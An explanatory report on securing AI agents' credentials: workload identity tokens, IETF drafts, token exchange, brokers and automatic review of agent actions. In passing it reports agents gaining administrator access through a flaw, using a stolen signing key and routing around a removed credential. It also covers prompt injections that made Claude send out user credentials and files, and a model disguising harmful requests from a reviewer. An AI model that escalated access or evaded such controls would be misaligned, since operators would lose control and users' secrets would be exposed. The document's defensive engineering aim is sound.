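A Kubernetes token identifies the caller, and the service that receives it controls what the caller may do. None of these fields makes the token read-only, so the team has to set a rule on the mirror that allows "package-reader" only to download packages. If somebody later lets that account upload to the mirror, all 1,000 existing tokens immediately allow uploads.

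For each request, the mirror would make these checks:

1. The signature matches one of the cluster's public keys, and the issuer is the evaluation cluster.
2. The audience is "package-mirror", and the token hasn't expired.
3. The API server confirms that the pod still exists.
4. The request is a download that "package-reader" is allowed to make.

The mirror could cache the API server's response for a minute to avoid querying it for every package. With 1,000 active containers, it would then send at most about 17 requests a second.

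The old log would show that "research-shared" downloaded a certain package at 12:14. The new one could also record the pod's name, run-0417, along with its unique ID and the token ID. But the team has to make sure the mirror records those fields. Many programs log only the subject, which here is the same for every pod. If the mirror did that, the new log would be no more useful than the old one.

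Suppose an engineer notices strange requests from run-0417 at 12:20 and deletes the pod. The API server stops accepting the pod's token once the pod is gone, or at the latest a minute after its scheduled deletion time. The mirror rejects the token within another minute, and the other 999 containers keep installing packages. If the mirror checked only signatures and expiry times, a copy of the token would work until 13:00.

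Deleting the pod also destroys files and running processes that an investigator might want. To keep them, the team can block the pod's unique ID at the mirror and leave the container running. If the team deletes the pod, it should check whether Kubernetes will start a replacement automatically, because the new pod would have a new ID and a valid token.

A mirror can exchange a Kubernetes token for one of its own. JFrog describes a function of its software that checks a token from an outside issuer, compares the token's contents with rules, and returns a very short-lived JFrog token with the permissions those rules specify. The team would have to make sure that the JFrog token still identified the pod. The team would also rely on another token-issuing function on the mirror, and OpenAI's agents became administrators in June 2026 through a flaw in the function that renewed tokens.

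The new tokens are still bearer tokens, so anyone who holds one can use it. If run-0417 gave its token to run-0600, the mirror would accept it and record the wrong pod. Run-0600 can already download the same packages, so it would gain no extra access, but it could hide its activity. The mirror could detect some of this sharing by comparing the request's network address with that of the pod named in the token. Certificates from SPIRE would make sharing harder, because run-0417 would have to share a private key or relay run-0600's requests.

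These checks are pointless if the mirror also answers requests without a token. OpenAI's agents used such requests to start their second message board after the company had removed the shared credential. The team should test the mirror before the evaluation starts. A download with no token, an expired token or a token for another audience should return error 401, and an upload with a valid token should return error 403. If any request succeeds, the 1,000 separate tokens provide less protection than the team thinks.

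### When a signing key leaks

Someone who stole the cluster's signing key could forge a token for any of the 1,000 pods, and OpenAI warns customers that it may accept such tokens. Checking with the API server that the pod exists would catch a forged token for a nonexistent pod, but not one that uses the ID of a running pod. Kubernetes keeps no record of the tokens it issues, so the mirror can't check whether the cluster issued a given token.

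Replacing the signing key regularly limits the damage from a theft. AWS replaces the signing keys of its managed clusters every seven days. Even that schedule might not have helped in July 2026, when agents at OpenAI used the mirror's stolen key six days after the theft. After a routine replacement, issuers normally keep the old public key available for a while so that genuine tokens signed before the replacement still work, but this also lets forged tokens work. After a theft, the operator has to withdraw the old public key immediately, and every workload needs a new token.

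OpenAI caches the public keys it downloads from an issuer for 600 seconds, so if the issuer withdraws a key, OpenAI could accept tokens forged with the matching private key for up to ten more minutes. For self-hosted Kubernetes clusters, it uses a list of public keys that the customer uploads. If the customer replaces the cluster's key but forgets to remove the old one from the list, OpenAI could keep accepting tokens forged with the old private key indefinitely.

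The signing key is safer where an intruder can't copy it. SPIRE has plug-ins that control how the server stores its signing keys, and Kubernetes 1.34 has a beta feature that lets a separate service sign its tokens. An intruder who took over the API server might still request signatures from that service, but only until the operator regained control, whereas a copied key would keep working afterward.

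### How widely operators use these systems

Kubernetes gives pods bound tokens by default, so they are probably the most common of these credentials by a wide margin. Most pods use them only to contact their own cluster, if at all. The number of default tokens is therefore a poor measure of how many companies have replaced the static keys they use for other services.

Public services have been slower to accept certificates from workloads. API Evangelist, a site that catalogues companies' APIs, searched its catalogue in August 2026 and found only 13 providers that declared support for mutual TLS, in which both sides of a connection present certificates. The true number is probably higher, because a provider can support mutual TLS without declaring it in the file that API Evangelist searched. According to the site, companies use workload identity mainly inside their private networks.

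Support from AI companies is recent but fairly broad. OpenAI documents nine ways for a workload to obtain an identity, including Kubernetes, SPIFFE and the largest clouds, and Anthropic documents seven. Neither company has published how many customers have stopped using API keys.

Short-lived tokens expire automatically, but companies that adopt workload identity still have to delete the identities they no longer need. Sharma and Sedai report that 51% of the workload identities Microsoft observed in production were completely inactive. An inactive identity may have no valid token, but it keeps its permissions, and anyone who can start a matching workload can get a new token.

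### Standards for AI agents

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on workload identity called WIMSE. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, dated 6 July 2026, proposes that AI agents should use the same systems as other workloads. Its six authors include employees of AWS, Okta and OpenAI.

The draft requires each agent to have exactly one workload identifier, which can be a SPIFFE name, and a credential that expires. It recommends short lifetimes and calls static API keys an "antipattern" because they don't convey an identity, usually last a long time and are hard to replace. It also says the language model must not have access to the agent's credentials. The operator of a research cluster would break this rule by putting a token in a folder that the model could read through a shell. To comply, the operator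 would need a separate user account that the model can't use, or a broker outside the container.

Some members of the working group had doubts about the draft. According to IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a 3 June meeting, Yaron Sheffer supported the work but thought it read like a shopping list of standards. He wanted it to explain whether the WIMSE standards would be enough or would need OAuth for essential functions. At the July meeting, according to the IETF minutes, most speakers supported adopting the draft, but one objected that it confused its definitions and another doubted that all agents are workloads.

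Those definitions affect how much sharing the standard would allow. The draft says that agents must be "uniquely identified", but 1,000 copies of one evaluation agent could count as 1,000 agents or as 1,000 instances of one agent. If they count as one agent, an operator could follow the rule and still be unable to trace a request to the container that sent it. In July, WIMSE was updating the description of workloads and their instances in its separate architecture draft.

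Participants at the July meeting also discussed a proposal about agents that start other agents. The new agents often use the credentials of the agent that started them, so to a service, all the requests appear to come from a single agent. One participant asked how agents could share a credential if using it required proof of holding a private key. Another suggested that existing OAuth methods could prevent the sharing.

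The working group has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, a change the IETF recorded on 9 September. Adoption means the group will work on the text, which can still change a great deal before it becomes a standard. Several of the standards it depends on are also unfinished. In July, the draft on the format of workload credentials was in its last round of comments within the group, and its authors hoped to finish before the November meeting in San Francisco. The chairs had been reluctant to take on more work until the group completed its existing drafts.

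Federation doesn't yet have its own common standard. In June, two of the draft's authors shared links to the systems that OpenAI, Anthropic and the data company Snowflake had built. In July, a chair of the group said that the three existing implementations, probably the same three, weren't consistent with each other and that the group should look into it. Until they are consistent, a team that uses several providers has to write and check a different set of rules for each.

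In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper published in February for the institute's cybersecurity centre, which builds example systems from commercially available products. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on how organisations should identify agents, control what they can do and keep reliable records of their actions, and received more than 600 responses. The project to demonstrate these methods was still only planned when Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper, described the results at a conference on 10 November, according to the programme for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

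## How an agent's use of a credential can be narrowed

A service can use workload identity to identify the agent calling it, but it still has to determine what that agent may do. Suppose an online shop's agent has to change an order's status from "pending" to "shipped" in a database that holds 50,000 orders, customers' addresses and staff accounts. The agent only needs to change that one field, but the login that the shop's own software uses probably covers the whole database.

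### Tokens for one task

To create a task-scoped token, the operator's software translates the task into permissions, such as "update the status column of the orders table". The issuer puts these permissions into a short-lived token, and the database refuses any request that they don't allow.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine, which gets a token for each session with narrower permissions than the user's own credentials. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, outside the virtual machine, and that the token can be revoked without affecting them. The agent can still damage files in any folder that the user has opened to it for writing.

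An operator can also limit a credential to one stage of a task. The cloud version of Codex installs a project's software before the agent starts work. According to OpenAI, secrets that users configure there are available only during installation, and Codex removes them before the agent starts. This works well for a password needed to download packages, but not for one the agent needs later to update a database.

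Task scopes are hard to set when nobody knows the agent's steps beforehand. An agent that has to find out why last night's orders failed might need logs, source code and several databases. If the operator sets the scopes too narrowly, the work stops, as it would have for 21% of the tasks in Noyan's study. The password manager company 1Password argues that a one-time approval of a fixed set of scopes suits ordinary apps but not agents.

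An agent can start with a narrow token and request more access when it needs it. Agents often look for another route after a refusal, so it helps to give them a legitimate one. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex. When Codex requests an action outside its sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies it and gives a reason for any denial. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the denials. The shop's agent could similarly investigate with read-only access, then request permission to make a single change.

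### Acting for a person

Suppose Maria in customer support asks the agent to update the order. If the agent uses Maria's token, the log shows that Maria made the change. If the agent uses its own, the log doesn't show who asked for it. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a way to put both names in one token:

1. The agent sends the issuer Maria's token and its own. It also names the service it wants to contact and the permissions it needs.
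2. The issuer checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Maria.
3. The issuer returns a new token that names both of them and covers only the permissions it has approved. In the standard's worked example, the new token lasts one minute.
4. The agent presents the new token to the order service. That service can exchange it for a still narrower token before contacting the database.

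The standard calls this delegation. It also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only Maria, so the database can't distinguish the agent from her. An operator who wants to trace agents should therefore configure the issuer for delegation. Delegation could also help when agents start other agents, because a token can record the whole chain.

Token exchange makes it possible to reduce access at each handover, but under the standard the issuer decides whether to do so. An agent can also carelessly request more access than it needs. If it asks in one request for "read" at the order database and "write" at the shipping service, it is in effect asking for both permissions at both services. Two separate requests would avoid this.

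The exchange also leaves Maria's original token valid. An agent that holds her token could use it instead of the narrow one, so a trusted service outside the agent's container should make the exchange. Revoking Maria's token doesn't necessarily revoke tokens already made from it, so those tokens should be short-lived. Jones and colleagues also warn that if the issuer doesn't authenticate whoever requests an exchange, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others.

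Companies also record delegation in different ways. McGuinness (2026) says in an individual draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing standards supply the parts but no consistent way to combine them across token types. If a request passes through three companies' services, the last company may not learn that an agent was involved.

### Tokens tied to one holder

A token for one task still works for anyone who copies it, unless the issuer ties it to a particular sender. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* is a standard for doing this. The agent's software creates a private key and a matching public key, and the issuer links the token to the public key. For each request, the software signs a short proof with the private key and sends it in a header, as Spring's *OAuth 2.0 DPoP-bound Access Tokens* describes. The service checks the proof against the public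 key and refuses the token if the sender doesn't have the private key.

OpenAI's agents would have gained nothing by sharing the 14 exposed Hugging Face user tokens if using each token had also required proof of holding a private key that hadn't leaked with it.

Sender-bound tokens, like SPIRE's certificates, give much less protection once an agent can run commands where the private key is stored. Even if the key is in a security chip that never releases it, the agent may be able to use the chip to sign requests.

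The IETF discusses the same weakness in web applications, where malicious code on a page can use the page's signing key. The code can also create proofs dated in the future and send them elsewhere for later use. A service can prevent this by requiring every proof to include an unpredictable value that the service supplied. Even then, the malicious code can make requests while it runs on the page.

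### Credential brokers

A credential broker holds the secret and makes authorised requests on the agent's behalf. Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* (2026) describes one such broker, an open-source gateway from the security company Tuskira. The agent sends each request with a gateway key and the name of a profile, which lists the tools the agent may use. The gateway checks the key and then the profile. If the profile includes the tool, the gateway takes the real credential from an encrypted store, attaches it and forwards the request. Otherwise, it returns an error and logs the attempt.

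The agent holds the gateway key but never, for example, the GitHub token. An operator can tie each key to one profile, so that a leaked key gives access only to the tools in that profile. If a key isn't tied to a profile, anyone who has it can select any profile. If a team gave the same unrestricted key to 1,000 containers, that key would be another shared credential, with access to everything that any profile allows.

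AI companies now build brokers into their own products. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, a proxy outside the sandbox attaches credentials to requests. According to *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (Help Net Security, 2026), the proxy covers tools connected through the Model Context Protocol and "supported API calls", so customers should check how an agent reaches anything else. *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents also keeps credentials out of the environment where model-written code runs.

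An exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026 supports keeping secrets out of an agent's reach. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but included a step to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. If a broker had held the credentials, Claude would have had no file to send.

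### 1Password and Codex

*1Password is now a trusted access layer for OpenAI's Codex* (Kromhout van der Meer and Menke, 2026) describes a design that is only partly a broker. Suppose a developer asks Codex to build an app that needs a database password. Codex connects to a 1Password program on the developer's computer and can create an "environment", a named collection of the app's secrets. Codex can list and manage the names of the secrets, but the program doesn't return their values. When the app runs, it reads the values from a file that 1Password provides in memory, so nobody has to save the password to disk.

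The app still receives the actual password, whereas a full broker would contact the database for the app and keep the password to itself.

Kromhout van der Meer and Menke don't say whether commands that Codex runs can read the file in memory. By default, Codex's sandbox lets commands read most files that the user can read, including configuration files with API keys, according to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*. The sandbox also turns off network access by default, which makes it harder to send a secret elsewhere. Codex may also have written the app, and an app with the password can print the password or use it to delete data.

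1Password's integration with Claude's web browsing is closer to a full broker. The user approves a particular login, and 1Password enters it directly on the web page. Anthropic says the password never enters Claude's context (the text the model works from) and that access ends with the task. Until then, Claude can presumably do anything on the website that a logged-in user can.

### Harmful requests that the rules allow

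An agent can misuse a broker by making a harmful request that the broker's rules permit. Hidden instructions in a web page or file could lead the agent to make such a request, and the broker would then be a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

Claude Cowork's network filter had to allow requests to Anthropic's own API. Someone outside Anthropic showed that a malicious file could give Claude hidden instructions and an attacker's API key, causing Claude to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account. The filter let the upload through because it checked only the destination address.

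Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. A broker's rules should likewise cover the account and the operation as well as the service. The broker should also take important details from a source the agent can't change. If the shop's broker takes the order number from Maria's support request, hidden instructions can't redirect the agent to another order.

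Logs are less useful when hidden instructions have misled an agent. Anthropic notes that the log then shows only a successful, authorised request. An investigator can use it to find which agent made the request, but may not notice that anything was wrong.

### Many secrets in one place

A broker for a whole company may hold hundreds of credentials, so an attacker who takes it over can get them all at once. The compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 showed how this could happen. LiteLLM is a widely used gateway for calling many companies' AI models, and it often holds the API keys for them.

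LiteLLM's automated build system ran a security scanner, Trivy, without specifying which version to use. HackerNoon's *I spent 48 hours responding to the LiteLLM supply chain attack* explains that attackers had compromised Trivy and the altered scanner copied the token LiteLLM used to publish new versions. On 24 March the attackers used this token to publish malicious versions on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. HackerNoon reports that PyPI blocked these versions about 45 minutes later.

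Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* reports that the malicious versions stole cloud credentials, login keys and Kubernetes Secrets. Willison's (2026) list also includes command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. In August, eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reported that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. This is an estimate, and the attackers may not have used most of the credentials.

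HackerNoon argues that the attackers chose LiteLLM because it can have access to every AI model key in a company. That is plausible, but the malicious code also searched for many credentials unrelated to AI models, so a developer's laptop with dozens of old keys would have been a good target even without a broker running on it.

A broker reduces the number of places that hold copies of a company's keys, but makes the remaining copies more valuable to a thief. Operators can limit the damage by giving each team its own broker, using short-lived credentials where services accept them, and restricting the broker's outgoing connections. They should also install specific, reviewed versions of the broker's software. LiteLLM could have kept its publishing token out of the job that ran the scanner, since scanning doesn't require publishing packages.

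### Updating one row

The shop could give its agent a static administrator key, a one-hour token for the status column, or access to a broker that can only mark an order as shipped. If the shop uses the broker, the support system records that the agent's job concerns order 4172, and the agent asks the broker to mark that order as shipped. The broker checks the agent's identity and assigned job, confirms that the order is still pending, and runs a fixed database command. It then revokes the permission so the agent can't reuse it.

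| | Administrator key | One-hour token | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | A key to the whole database | A token for the status column | Its own identity, but no database credential |
| What it can change | Everything, including staff accounts | The status of all 50,000 orders | Order 4172, from "pending" to "shipped" |
| What a stolen copy allows | Full control until somebody revokes the key | Changes to any order's status for up to an hour | At most the same update, if the job is still open |
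| What the log can show | The administrator's name | The agent's name, and Maria's if the token includes it | The agent, Maria's request and the exact update |
| What can still go wrong | The agent deletes the database | The agent marks every order as shipped | The agent marks order 4172 as shipped too early |

The token protects the addresses and staff accounts, but an agent that leaves the order number out of its command could still mark all 50,000 orders as shipped in seconds. The limited PostgreSQL accounts that Kaya and colleagues tested had a similar weakness. Some databases can restrict an account to particular rows, which would bring the token's protection much closer to the broker's.

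The broker takes more work, because an engineer has to write and maintain each operation. If Maria also wants to correct the address, the agent can't do it until somebody adds that operation. The broker would also have to check the warehouse's records to stop the agent from marking an order too early. The extra work is worthwhile for changes that agents make often or that are hard to undo. For open-ended investigation, read-only access to a copy of the data is probably more practical.

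### Approval requests

An operator can have a person approve requests that the normal rules don't cover, but people soon stop reading the requests carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission requests. 1Password's Codex integration could have the same problem. It requests permission at every step of configuring an environment, according to IT Brew's *New partnership between 1Password and OpenAI provides access tools, privacy*.

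The 93% figure is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, because most of the requests may have been harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Users' efforts to avoid the requests are better evidence. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Since a Python program can do almost anything its user can, that rule removes most of the sandbox's protection.

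Companies can reduce the number of permission requests by letting agents work freely inside firm limits. A sandbox cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. With OpenAI's automatic reviewer, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and the other 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and denies seven. Codex finds another way to continue after four of the denials and asks the user about the other three.

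The reviewer still makes mistakes. In OpenAI's tests with artificial cases, it denied 90.3% of the actions in which an agent went too far on its own initiative. If its mistakes were independent, it would have about a 64% chance of approving at least one of ten such actions. OpenAI stops a run after repeated denials, so most agents wouldn't get ten attempts. The reviewer also checks only requests to leave the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless. Automatic review can reduce approval fatigue, but a credential's scope still has to limit what an agent can do when the reviewer is wrong.

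### OpenAI's persistent agents

Persistent agents, which keep running from one task to the next, are harder to limit with task-scoped tokens because they may need access to many systems for months. In November 2026, OpenAI described how it runs them in *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*. (OpenClaw is open-source software for running agents.) OpenAI combines trusted control services, Codex's sandbox, automatic review, agent identity and monitoring.

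An agent with its own identity can have different permissions from the employees it helps. One 1Password customer did this on a small scale after installing OpenClaw on a main laptop and becoming alarmed by how much it could reach. The customer moved it to a separate computer and gave the agent its own email address and 1Password account.

Control services have to run where the agent can't change them, or the agent could rewrite its own limits. *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) describes a related platform that began at OpenAI, which is testing it internally. The platform puts firm boundaries between trusted and untrusted workloads and gives agents fine-grained permissions.

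Lin reports that OpenAI already runs OpenClaw agents with full access to codebases and plugins. One of them, Androidclaw, can investigate a fault, write a fix and merge it into the company's code, according to OpenAI employee RJ Marsan. If Androidclaw merged a harmful change, giving the agent its own identity would help OpenAI trace the change and cut off the agent's access. OpenAI would have to rely on review and testing to stop the change beforehand, because the agent needs permission to merge code to do its job.
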